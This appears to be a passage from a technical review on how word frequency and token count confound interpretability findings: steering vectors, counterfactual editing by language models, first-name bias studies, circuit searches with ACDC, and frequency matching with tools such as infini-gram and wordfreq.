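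A steering vector that contains only frequency information might appear to control a concept such as formality. Near the output, shifting an activation against the frequency direction raises the logits of rare tokens. Suppose the shift adds 0.5 to a token's logit for each tenfold drop in frequency. If one token is 100 times rarer than another, its logit rises by 1 relative to the other's, which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7. The model would then use rarer words, and a reader might judge the text more formal. This is an inference from how the output matrix works, and the effect of adding a vector in an earlier layer is harder to predict.

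Agreement between a concept vector, a probe and steering is also weaker evidence than it seems if all three come from the same pairs. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, show why the three should agree in theory. Under their assumptions, the activation difference for a pair that differs only in concept $k$ is approximately

$$\tilde{A}_k \left[\log p(c_k \mid x_1) - \log p(c_k \mid x_0)\right],$$

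where $p(c_k \mid x)$ contains the probabilities of the concept's possible values given text $x$. The same matrix $\tilde{A}_k$ determines the concept's direction, the effect of steering and the weights of a good probe.

They tested this with existing counterfactual data for 27 concepts by multiplying the normalized difference vectors by the weights of probes trained on the same data. As predicted, the results were close to 1 for matching concepts and lower for the others. A nuisance specific to one concept would affect both that concept's vector and its probe, so the two would still agree. It would be easier to spot a nuisance shared by many concepts, because it would raise the values for pairs of different concepts. Liu and colleagues also stress that even human annotators find it hard to write pairs that differ in only one concept.

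### Where a consistent difference comes from

The mean frequency difference has two main sources: the vocabulary of the concept and the editor's own habits. Let $v$ be the average difference in log frequency between words that express the concept and words that don't, and let $r$ be the amount by which the editor's word choice shifts log frequency in any text it edits. If the editor wrote the version with the concept in a share $q$ of the pairs, then

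$$\overline{\Delta F} = v + (2q - 1)\,r.$$

Suppose $v = -0.5$ and $r = -0.3$. The mean difference is −0.8 if the editor always adds the concept and −0.2 if it always removes it. With equal numbers of additions and removals, the editor's habits cancel out and the mean difference is −0.5. The same reasoning applies to token count.

Some concepts are naturally expressed in rarer words. The formal "commence" is rarer than "start", the technical "myocardial" is rarer than "heart", and "abhor" is rarer than "dislike", which expresses a weaker emotion. Specific words also tend to be rarer than general ones, as "whisper" is rarer than "talk". Cheng and colleagues found that in such verb pairs from the dictionary database WordNet, the general verbs were on average about three times as frequent as the specific ones. Whether rarity is a nuisance or part of what makes a word formal depends on how formality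 is defined.

When texts are edited in only one direction, the measured difference includes any other changes the editor tends to make. Reber and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that tested whether a reward model scores film reviews differently when they start with a vowel, which should have almost no effect. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel and had GPT-4o rewrite all reviews to change the first letter. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, although it was told to change nothing else.

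One review with typos started with a vowel and had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it so that it didn't start with a vowel, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite gives an effect of −2.0 for starting with a vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote the text again to start with a vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the expected effect of zero. Across the dataset, the error of the single-rewrite comparison grew with the share of misspelled words, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

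Rewriting a text twice can remove the effect of editing habits that change both versions equally, but not a difference in the vocabulary that comes with the concept. Reber and colleagues assume that the editor's unintended changes don't depend on whether it adds or removes the property. An editor would violate that assumption if it used rare words whenever it made a text formal and common words whenever it made one plain.

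### Which words editor models prefer

Language models seem to rewrite text in fairly consistent ways. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 news articles in its own words while keeping all the facts.

| Average per article | Original | Rewrite | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency (share of English text) | 0.00726 | 0.00669 | −7.6% |
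| Word length in characters | 4.95 | 5.25 | +6.1% |
| Number of words | 511 | 496 | −2.7% |
| Surprisal per token | 2.95 | 2.76 | −6.5% |

Cekini and colleagues averaged plain frequencies instead of their logarithms, so very common words dominate the average, and its drop doesn't necessarily mean that the nouns and verbs became rarer. "The" makes up about 5% of English text, so replacing six occurrences of it with rare words in a 511-word article would lower the average by about 0.0006, the whole observed drop. Replacing a word that occurs once in 10,000 words with one 100 times rarer would lower the average by only 0.0000002, although the word's log frequency would fall by 2.

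Two other studies make it plausible that a loss of function words explains part of the drop. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* reports that texts written with language models use words that are longer and learned later in life, but also fewer stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of"). *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that three models reduced the share of determiners, such as "the", by 25% to 50% when they revised student essays.

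Cekini and colleagues did not count the tokens in the articles. Judging by their averages, the rewrites had about 3% fewer words but 3% more characters, so the token count could have risen or fallen. The fall in surprisal shows that a text can have rarer words on average and still be easier for a model to predict.

These habits persist when models are instructed to make only minimal edits. With that instruction, the models tested by Abdulhai and colleagues still raised the share of adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. Human revisions of the same essays typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5%. The three models also moved the essays in a common direction in sentence-embedding space, whereas human revisions moved them in many directions. Averaging over pairs does not remove such a common shift. However, the essays were all about self-driving cars, and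 the models received expert feedback on them, so their task was broader than changing one concept.

The preferences also depend on the editor. According to *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025), articles revised by language models had a higher proportion of long words and a lower proportion of one-syllable words, and both changes were larger for Gemini than for GPT. The frequency difference within pairs can therefore change with the editor, so pairs by a second editor are a better test than more pairs by the first. But if both editors prefer longer words, part of the bias will remain.

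None of these studies measured edits meant to change a single concept. An editor that replaces one verb probably changes fewer function words than one that rewrites a whole article, but the verb's frequency may change more. *Beyond Agreement* (2024) comes closer, because it compares the length and the sophistication of the vocabulary in student essays before and after language models corrected, simplified or complicated them. However, simplifying or complicating an essay is partly meant to change its vocabulary.

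Researchers can ask the editor model to hold other properties constant. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) uses prompts that name the confounding concepts the editor should leave unchanged. This works only for properties that the researcher lists and the editor can control, and the editor may be unable to predict how another model's tokenizer will split a word. But the actual differences are easy to compute once the pairs are finished, because $\overline{\Delta K}$ requires only the tokenizer of the model under study and $\overline{\Delta F}$ requires only a list of word frequencies.

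## What do first-name substitutions show once token count is controlled?

Researchers have separated token count from a concept most carefully in experiments that swap first names. They typically change only the name in a text, for example from "Nancy" to "Nichelle", and attribute any change in the model's response or activations to the gender or ethnicity that people associate with the name. This method is still common. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), for instance, tests how language models screen résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, using 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of gender and ethnicity.

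Names also make token count easier to control. English has no common verb with the same meaning as "abhor", but it has dozens of first names associated with each demographic group, some common and some rare. A tokenizer keeps some of these names whole and splits others, so a researcher can compare names from different groups with the same token count, or names from one group with different token counts.

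### How frequency and token count differ between groups

If a researcher picks names without such controls, changing the group also changes frequency and token count. In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) counted how often 3,757 US first names appear in the training texts of BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and T5, or in public approximations of those texts. The table shows the names' median count in Wikipedia, which is part of BERT's training text, and the share of names that BERT's tokenizer keeps as a single token.

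| Group | Median count in Wikipedia | Single tokens in BERT |
|---|---|---|
| White male | 28,455 | 62% |
| Black male | 21,857 | 56% |
| Asian male | 10,102 | 33% |
| Hispanic male | 8,384 | 33% |
| White female | 5,968 | 31% |
| Asian female | 5,660 | 22% |
| Hispanic female | 3,372 | 12% |
| Black female | 1,566 | 8% |

The groups are in the same order in both columns. The median Black female name is about 18 times rarer than the median white male name, and BERT is much more likely to split Black female names into multiple tokens. Across individual names, the rank correlation between frequency and being a single token ranged from 0.63 in T5 to 0.84 in BERT.

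Newer tokenizers have the same pattern. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked twelve tokenizers on 7,469 fairly common names from Florida's voter register. They found that 47% of the white names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 18% of the Black names. The figures were 50% for male names and 26% for female names. The gaps remained after a statistical adjustment for the length of the name and the number of voters who have it. After that adjustment, the odds that a Black name was a single token were 0.42 times those of a white name.

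### Rare names and their contexts

Wolfe and Caliskan also measured how much a name's activation depends on the surrounding text. They took 1,000 sentences from Reddit that contained the name "Taylor" and replaced it with every other name in turn, so all names had the same contexts. For each name and layer, they calculated the average cosine similarity between the vectors $h_i$ from the $n = 1{,}000$ sentences:

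$$s = \frac{1}{n^2 - n} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \cos(h_i, h_j).$$

A self-similarity near 1 means that the context barely affects a name's vector. Rarer names had higher self-similarity in all four models. The rank correlation between name frequency and self-similarity ranged from −0.523 to −0.763 in the layers examined and was strongest in the first layer of XLNet.

This correlation does not separate frequency from token count. Multi-token names also had higher self-similarity than single-token names (0.84 compared with 0.77 in one of BERT's middle layers), and most rare names have several tokens. Wolfe and Caliskan concatenated the vectors of all the tokens in a multi-token name. The second token of a given name always follows the same first token, so part of its context is identical in every sentence. This alone could make a multi-token name more self-similar than an equally common single-token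 name.

They interpreted the result as overfitting, meaning that the models had tied rare names too closely to the few contexts in which they occurred during training. As evidence, they also compared a name's vectors at each layer with its initial embedding. Rare names seemed to change more between the input and later layers, with a rank correlation of up to 0.702 between frequency and similarity to the embedding.

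That finding resulted from a programming error. In November 2022, Wolfe reported in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* that the code had swapped the rows and columns of each layer's data before comparing them. After the correction, the correlation between frequency and similarity to the embedding was not statistically significant. The erratum does not affect the self-similarity results, but it removes the main reason to attribute them to overfitting. By Wolfe and Caliskan's criteria, a name whose vector stays about the same in every context could also be underfitted, meaning the model has done little to adapt it.

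### Changing one factor at a time

In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) tested whether token count could explain the apparent effect of demographic group. They sorted 686 names into 24 groups by four ethnicities, two genders and whether BERT splits the name into one, two or three tokens. Most groups had 30 names.

They fine-tuned BERT on Social IQa, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. The characters' names are arbitrary, so changing them should not change the answer. Another model then generated many wrong answers to 50 of the questions, which produced about 4.8 million new questions. For each name $n$ and each word $w$ in the wrong answers, An and Rudinger calculated a success rate:

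$$SR(w, n) = P(\text{BERT picks the wrong answer} \mid \text{it contains } w \text{ and the situation contains } n).$$

BERT selected 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent" in situations about Nichelle, a success rate of about 3.4%. The success rates for 736 words form a vector that describes how BERT treats a name.

To compare two groups of names, An and Rudinger averaged three randomly chosen vectors from each group to get two centres. They assigned every name to the group with the nearer centre and counted how many assignments were correct. If BERT represented both groups alike, the accuracy would be slightly above 50%, because the names that determine the centres are also among those being assigned. A permutation test accounts for this by shuffling the names between the two groups 10,000 times and repeating the procedure each time. The $p$-value is the share of shuffles with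 a higher accuracy than the real groups.

Nearly all pairs of groups were significantly different, most with an accuracy close to 100%.

| Held fixed | Varied | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token count, gender | Ethnicity | Black and white female names, one token each | perfectly separated |
| Token count, ethnicity | Gender | white male and white female names, one token each | more than 80% correct |
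| Token count, ethnicity | Gender | Asian male and Asian female names, one token each | not distinguishable |
| Ethnicity, gender | Token count | Black female names with one and with three tokens | separated |

BERT treats names from the same demographic group differently depending on how many tokens they have, so token count can distort comparisons between groups. But it doesn't explain all the differences between groups, since most of them remain when all the names have the same token count. A demographic effect found without controlling token count is therefore probably real, but may have been measured wrongly.

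The accuracy is a poor measure of the size of either effect. Each success rate is an average over many questions, so even a small difference can separate two groups perfectly if it is consistent. The experiment therefore can't show what share of an uncontrolled name effect comes from token count.

It also measures the model's behaviour, not its activations. If BERT gives different answers for two names, it must process them differently somewhere, but the success rates don't show in which layer this happens or in which direction the activations move.

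An and Rudinger controlled token count but did not match the groups for frequency. They counted how often 608 names appeared in Wikipedia and a collection of books and plotted the results. Single-token names were more frequent on average, while names with two or more tokens had similar, lower frequencies. Comparing one-token with two-token names therefore also changes frequency, so comparing two-token with three-token names is a cleaner test of token count. Frequency could also contribute to the differences between ethnicities at a fixed token count, if white single-token names are more common than Black ones.

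### Other models and an attempted remedy

The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 followed the same trend but were weaker. An and Rudinger suggest that the tokenizers may be one reason. BERT keeps "Nancy" whole, but the other two split it into "N" and "ancy", so a pair of names with equal token counts in BERT may have unequal counts in GPT-2. Even within GPT-2, a name's token count may depend on its position, because the tokenizer treats a word with a space before it as a different string.

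Small groups could also have weakened the results, because they make a real difference harder to distinguish from chance. RoBERTa and GPT-2 had single tokens for only nine of the available Hispanic male names and eight of the Hispanic female names, compared with 30 of each in BERT's sample.

An and Rudinger then tried to remove the differences by changing BERT's fine-tuning data. They added copies of the training questions with new names so that all demographic groups and token counts were about equally common, which made the dataset 16 times larger. After fine-tuning on this data, BERT still treated the groups differently. The differences therefore probably come mostly from pre-training, where names have very different frequencies and contexts, and fine-tuning on balanced data is not enough to override them.

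### Frequency when token count cannot vary

Country names provide a test of frequency with token count held fixed. In *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) examined the 134 countries whose names are single tokens in BERT, averaging each name's activations over the last four layers. The rarest tenth of the names had an average cosine similarity of 0.610 with one another, compared with 0.582 for the most common tenth, so rare names were slightly harder to tell apart. When all the names appeared in identical contexts, frequency explained 9% of the variation in how similar a country was to the others.

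The effect on activations was small but could still mislead a researcher. A country's frequency in the training text had a correlation of 0.82 with its gross domestic product, so the effect could be mistaken for evidence that BERT represents wealth.

For countries whose names BERT splits, the result also depends on how a researcher combines the pieces. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the pieces' vectors, names with more pieces had shorter vectors, with a correlation of −0.92 between average length and number of pieces. When they used only the first piece, the correlation was 0.22. Averaging shortens the vector because piece vectors that point in different directions partly cancel out.

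Frequency caused a much larger problem in a study of static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, so token count played no part. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) sampled from a collection of 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They trained a shared Word2Vec model on about a million tweets from all the areas, then continued its training separately for each area on 500,000 of that area's tweets. They scored each area with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures whether white names are closer than Black names to pleasant words such as "love" and further from unpleasant ones. A higher score is supposed to indicate more anti-Black bias in the tweets.

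They then compared the scores with five measures of racial attitudes and segregation in the same areas. The table gives standardized regression coefficients for three of these measures.

| Measure | No controls | Standard controls | Control for name frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

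All five relationships were still statistically significant with the standard controls, which include poverty, education and population density. None remained significant when the researchers controlled instead for how often Black names occurred relative to white names.

Word2Vec tends to place words of similar frequency close together, and positive words are more common than negative ones. Rare names therefore end up closer to negative words, whatever people write about them. In areas with few Black residents, Black names are rare in the tweets, so the WEAT score is high.

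Van Loon and colleagues' results support a more limited conclusion than their claim that the measured bias is a complete artefact of the method, because a coefficient that is no longer significant is not necessarily zero. The segregation coefficient, for example, is −0.12 with either set of controls but significant only with the standard ones. Still, the implicit-bias result shows that frequency alone can account for most of a relationship that several ordinary controls left almost unchanged.

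It is less clear whether the same thing happens in transformers. Wolfe and Caliskan applied a version of the WEAT to BERT's activations and, using lists of 25 words, found a correlation of 0.492 between the frequency of minority names and their closeness to pleasant words. The correlation was −0.021 with lists of eight words. In GPT-2, it was close to zero with lists of either length.

### Gender in the activations of current models

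More recent research measures gender in the activations themselves. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) derived a gender direction in four models from nine word pairs such as "she" and "he". They placed 470 first names in the same Wikipedia sentences and measured each name's position along this direction. The position correlated with the share of women among people with that name at 0.65 in Llama 3.1 and 0.40 in Mistral. When the researchers asked the models directly whether a name was male or female, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.91.

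An and colleagues mention frequency and token count as known influences on how models treat names, but did not control for either. Frequency could have raised the correlations with the gender direction. "He" is more common than "she" in most English text, so a direction from "he" to "she" may also point towards rarer words, and female names tend to be rarer than male ones.

Another experiment in the same paper avoids most of this problem. The researchers inserted a name into prompts that mentioned different occupations and compared its activation before and after the occupation. Occupations with many women, such as nurse, moved the name's activation towards the female end of the direction, and occupations with many men moved it towards the male end. The name is the same in every prompt, so its own frequency and token count can't explain why "nurse" and "comedian" have different effects. The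 occupation words can still differ in frequency and token count.

### Token count in current models

Nayeem and Rafiei ran the opposite experiment, holding the demographic group fixed and varying token count. They formed 200 pairs of names. In each pair, one name is a single token in Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-3B, and all three models split the other into two or three tokens. The paired names belonged to the same demographic group and were similar in length and in frequency among Florida voters.

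Each name appeared in a prompt that described someone, such as a fellowship applicant, and ended with "In one adjective, [NAME] seems". Nayeem and Rafiei converted the activation at an intermediate layer into probabilities for a list of adjectives. They multiplied each probability by the adjective's weight, such as 5.00 for "excellent", 0.94 for "promising" and −3.13 for "lacking", and added the results. They used half of the pairs to choose the adjectives and layers, and the other half to test them.

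| Task | Average difference in score (single token minus split) | Shift in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship: promise | 0.131 | 2.7 points |
| Hiring: competence | 0.072 | 2.3 points |
| Medical assessment: concern | 0.059 | 2.2 points |
| Lending: trustworthiness | 0.051 | 2.3 points |

In the medical task, a higher score means more worry about the patient, so single-token names did not get uniformly more favourable adjectives. The average differences were positive in all eight demographic groups, but they came mostly from Qwen, where they ranged from 0.154 to 0.366, compared with 0.002 to 0.026 in Llama. Ministral's results were mixed, with a negative difference for lending. The sign also depended on the layer, with the differences for hiring and medical assessment reversing at the models' output.

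Within each model and task, the difference was consistent across names. Subtracting the average difference in the first half of the pairs from the differences in the second half removed 73% to 97% of the second half's average difference, so averaging over more names would not remove a bias of this kind.

Token count may not be the only cause. Nayeem and Rafiei matched the names by voter count, but nobody outside the companies knows how often each name occurs in the models' training text. Because tokenizers favour frequent strings, a single-token name probably occurs more often in that text than a split name with the same number of voters. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* gives stronger evidence that giving a string its own token has an effect in itself, and reports that this effect grows during training. However, it measures the probability of a string, not a concept in the activations.

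Neither of these experiments on current models tests whether a demographic effect in the activations remains when token count is held fixed, as An and Rudinger tested for BERT's answers. Most of the data for this test already exist. An and colleagues could repeat their correlation between gender and activation separately for names with one, two and three tokens, and compare names of similar frequency within each group.

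## Does a frequency-related difference mean that the model computes differently?

An activation depends on the input and the computation. A model can apply the same procedure to a rare word and a common one and still produce different activations, just as long multiplication gives different intermediate results for different numbers. To find out whether a model uses a separate mechanism for rare words, researchers have to compare the computations themselves, ideally on a task that stays the same while word frequency changes.

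In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues searched for the parts of a model that do a task. The search selected different parts for rare and common words, but each set also worked for most other words.

### How a search finds a circuit

A circuit is a small part of a model that can perform a particular task nearly as well as the whole model. Its components are attention heads and feed-forward networks, and its edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another. The largest model in the study, with 1.4 billion parameters, has 80,581 edges.

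The search method, ACDC, starts with all the edges and removes those that the task doesn't need. It uses a clean version of each input, $x$, and a corrupted version, $\tilde{x}$, which lacks the information the task requires. To test an edge, it replaces the activation that passes along it with the one from the corrupted input. It removes the edge if

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_{C \setminus \{e\}}(\cdot \mid x, \tilde{x})\right) < \tau.$$

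Here $C$ is the set of edges still in the circuit, $e$ is the edge under test, and $p_{\text{base}}$ is the prediction of the complete model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely.

The result can depend on small details. If two edges carry the same information, removing one does little harm, but the other then becomes necessary. A slight change in the inputs can determine which one is kept. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) contains a theorem that, under certain assumptions, one task can have several circuits with no parts in common.

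### A copying task with rare and common words

Each prompt in the main experiment has 21 tokens: five random words, a target word, ten other words, and the first five words again. The model has to predict the target. The corrupted version replaces the repeated words with random ones, so the model has no pattern to continue. The words' meanings don't matter, so their frequency can change without changing the task.

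Bayat Makou and colleagues counted how often each token occurs in the Pythia models' public training text. They formed four frequency bands of 703 words each, and within a band the most common word is about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest. Every word is lowercase and a single token, and all four bands have the same distribution of word lengths. A fifth condition, the control, uses words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They searched for circuits in five models, using three independent sets of prompts for each of the five conditions, and obtained 75 circuits.

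The four larger models predicted the target correctly at least 92.9% of the time in every frequency band. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, was correct 30.1% of the time for the rarest words and 67.0% for the most common.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Two differences between the circuits could indicate specialization by word frequency. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were larger. In the largest model, for example, circuits contained 3.2% of all edges for the rarest band and 2.5% for the most common. In all five models, two circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than two from different bands.

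However, circuits from the same band also differed a lot. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a band, yet each circuit was about equally accurate on the other sets of prompts. A comparison of edges alone therefore can't show whether two circuits work differently.

A cross-condition transfer test provides functional evidence because it measures how well a circuit from one condition performs in another. The researchers started with the edges that appear in all five conditions (the universal core). They then added the edges found in only one condition and measured the gain in accuracy in that condition and in the other four.

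| Model | Gain in the edges' own condition | Average gain in the others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.2 points | 9.9 points | 81% |
| 160 million | 30.4 | 28.2 | 93% |
| 410 million | 45.0 | 43.4 | 96% |
| 1 billion | 51.3 | 48.5 | 94% |
| 1.4 billion | 75.6 | 73.3 | 97% |

Edges that the search found only for rare words helped with common words almost as much. The same number of random edges added only 1 to 3 points. In the four larger models, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions were enough to reach at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.

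The shared edges also include the known mechanism for copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token, attend to the token that followed it, and raise that token's probability. In the one-billion-parameter model, every head the researchers classified as an induction head belongs to the universal core.

In the largest model, circuits transferred better from rarer words to more common ones than in the other direction. Circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands were 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. Even so, a circuit found with common words may lack connections that the model needs for rare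 words.

### Two ways to test a circuit

The outcome also depends on how strictly researchers isolate the circuit. Suppose the search keeps one of a head's 40 outgoing edges. Edge-level evaluation leaves only that edge intact and corrupts the other 39. Source-level evaluation, which is more common, leaves all 40 intact because they come from the same head.

In the largest model, the universal core was about 12% accurate at edge level and about 97% at source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 points. Source-level evaluation can therefore make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect, because much of the circuit's measured performance comes from connections that the search did not select. It also hides that different sets of edges can perform the same function.

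### Frequency remains visible in the activations

The researchers also exchanged activations between prompts from different bands, which is simple because all the prompts have the same number of tokens. They replaced the residual stream at the final position and checked whether the model then predicted the other prompt's target. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

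This evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The researchers report the result for the layer where the exchange worked best, which in three of the five models was the last or second-to-last. By then the activation already contains the answer, so replacing it is almost the same as replacing the output. The exchange shows that the model represents the answer in a similar form for rare and common words, but it is weaker evidence of how the model computes the answer. The results for the two largest models are more informative, because several layers come after the exchange.

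The activations still contained information about frequency. A further search found that the information distinguishing the frequency bands occupied 12 to 32 dimensions out of 512 to 2,048. A small part of the activation can therefore differ reliably between rare and common words while the model performs the same task in much the same way. Likewise, even if the activations for texts with "love" and texts with "abhor" did differ because of the concept, that would not show that the model has a separate mechanism for revulsion.

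Predictions for rare words also settled in later layers. The researchers converted the activations at each layer into predictions and recorded when these matched the final output. They matched after 78% to 90% of the layers for rare words and after 61% to 72% for common ones. In the largest model, the delay was about seven of its 24 layers (29%). A researcher who compares activations for a rare and a common word in those layers would be comparing an unfinished prediction with a finished one, and could mistake a difference in timing for a difference in content.

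### Could the tests have detected a separate mechanism?

To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. In six models, disabling the attention heads in the upper layers impaired only copying, and disabling the feed-forward networks there impaired only the memorized answers. These models therefore used different components for the two rules.

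In these models, the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other rule. Overlap, measured as shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit, was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. The method can therefore detect a clear separation, but this experiment doesn't show that it would detect a subtle one in a model trained on ordinary text.

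For frequency, the smallest band-specific advantage that the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. In the test, edges specific to one condition helped 1.6 to 2.9 points more in that condition than elsewhere, and the difference was statistically significant in all five models.

The researchers consider this an artefact of using activations from corrupted inputs, because the advantage disappeared when they set those activations to zero. But doing so also left the three largest models with almost no accuracy, so there was little to compare. When they used average activations, the advantage was not significant, though in the three largest models it grew to between 4.8 and 6.9 points. There may therefore still be a small amount of real specialization.

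### A second task

The researchers repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement. The model had to choose "is" or "are" to match a subject, with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. Both nouns came from the same frequency band. Edges specific to one band again helped on the other bands almost as much as on their own, with ratios of 94% to 99%. Only the 410-million-parameter model showed a significant 1.9-point advantage for a circuit on its own band.

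However, rare nouns did not consistently have larger circuits. In four of the five models, transfer was better from common to rare nouns than from rare to common. The larger circuits for rare words therefore seem to be specific to the copying task.

Both tasks are narrow, and the models are small. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced these models, reports that during training, those with at least 2.8 billion parameters developed a correlation between accuracy and the frequency of relevant terms. The correlation was largely absent from smaller models, and every model in the circuit study is below that size.

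ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all token positions together, so it can't detect whether the model uses the same connection at different positions for rare and common words. It also can't detect whether the model uses different features inside the same component for these words, such as those that a sparse autoencoder might find.

### Evidence that models treat rare tokens differently

The copying task comes from *Illusion or Algorithm?*, in which Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) found that models copy rare tokens less accurately. They used a token's position in the vocabulary as a rough measure of frequency, because tokenizers add common tokens first. In every Pythia model, accuracy was lower for tokens later in the vocabulary, with a correlation of −0.76 in the largest model (12 billion parameters). The accuracy gap between common and rare tokens narrowed early in training but did not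 close.

Niu and colleagues conclude that copying is not a purely symbolic procedure that works equally well for any token. However, part of the drop in accuracy for rare tokens may come from the kind of token rather than its frequency, because the samples from each part of the vocabulary can include word fragments. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used only whole words of matched length, frequency significantly affected accuracy only in the smallest model. Lower accuracy could also mean that the same mechanism works less reliably for rare tokens.

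Research on neurons, the individual units of a feed-forward network, gives more direct evidence that models process rare and common tokens differently. *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) examines the last layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models. The researchers fixed one neuron at a time at its average value and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. For common tokens, the neurons' influence declined smoothly from the most influential to the least. For rare tokens, about 1% of the neurons had much more influence than expected from this pattern.

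Rare tokens seem to reach these neurons through the same attention heads as other tokens, rather than through a separate pathway. A follow-up paper, *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025), found a correlation of 0.89 between attention patterns for rare and common tokens. Disabling the most influential attention head reduced the neurons' activity by about 8%, hardly more than disabling a random head, while disabling all the heads in a layer reduced it by 42% to 45%.

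In the circuit results, a layer's whole feed-forward network is a single component, so rare and common words can rely on different neurons within it and still have the same circuit. Whether the model "computes differently" therefore depends on the level at which researchers describe the computation.

The neuron results also concern how the model predicts a rare token, not how it processes one it has already read. In "I abhor my dog", the model predicts "abhor" at the position of "I", where the text is still identical to "I love my dog", so the special neurons can't cause a difference there. They could contribute to a difference later in the sentence if reading "abhor" leads the model to assign higher probabilities to rarer words.

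## How are substitutes matched for frequency, and what does matching cost?

Frequency matching means choosing substitutes about as common as the words they replace. The method is simple, but it limits which words a researcher can study, and for some concepts the remaining words are unusual examples.

### Choosing a corpus and counting

Ideally, the frequencies come from the model's own training text, which is possible for a few open models. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search engine that counts how often any sequence of tokens appears in a very large collection of text. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the collection includes the Pile, the training text of the Pythia models, and about 4.6 trillion tokens of training text for OLMo 2.

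Words and tokens need separate counts. Most of infini-gram's indexes use Llama 2's tokenizer, and a search only finds matches at token boundaries, so searching for "a" counts the token " a", not the letter. These counts are not token frequencies for a model with a different tokenizer. They can also overstate a word's frequency. For example, if a tokenizer splits "abhorrent" into " ab", "hor" and "rent", a search for "abhor" also counts "abhorrent".

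*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a newer version of the tool, indexes the raw bytes of the text, so it does not depend on a tokenizer. It counts short strings in under half a second. However, a search for "love" also counts "glove" and "beloved", and it misses "Love" at the start of a sentence because searches are case-sensitive (infini-gram mini, *API Endpoint*).

A researcher can estimate token frequencies by running the model's own tokenizer on a sample of the training text. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* estimated frequencies in the Pile from a sample of 14.3 billion tokens, roughly 4% of the dataset. If occurrences are independent, a count of $c$ has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{c}$. A token that occurs once in 100 million tokens would appear about 143 times in this sample, with an error of 8%. For a token ten times rarer, the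 error would be 26%. The real errors are probably larger, because a rare word often occurs several times in the same document.

### When the training text is closed

The Pile is public, so a larger sample can always improve these estimates. Most commercial models' training text is secret, so researchers have to estimate word frequencies from another corpus.

One option is to use a general word list such as Speer's *wordfreq*, which combines up to eight kinds of source, including Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books and social media. For each word, it drops the highest and lowest frequencies and averages the rest. The data end in about 2021, and Speer does not expect to update them. The reason is in the title of Research Live's article, *Language research project ceases as generative AI has ‘polluted the data’*. An older list is probably good enough for established words such as "love" and "abhor",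 but it is less suitable for slang and technical terms that have spread since 2021.

The list can also mislead automatic matching in two ways. A word missing from it gets a default value that is a tenth of the value for the rarest word on the longer lists, which exaggerates how much rarer the missing word is. If a query contains several words, the program assumes that they often occur together. For example, it estimates that "owl-flavored" occurs about once in 500,000 words, which Speer describes as a huge overestimate.

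Researchers can also count words in public web text, but frequencies differ between collections. In its documentation's examples, infini-gram mini finds "University of Washington" 893,632 times in a web crawl from January 2025 and 3,202,538 times in DCLM-baseline, a dataset for training language models. Relative to the amount of text, the phrase is almost twice as common in DCLM-baseline. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by counting in two collections and keeping only word pairs with matching frequencies in both.

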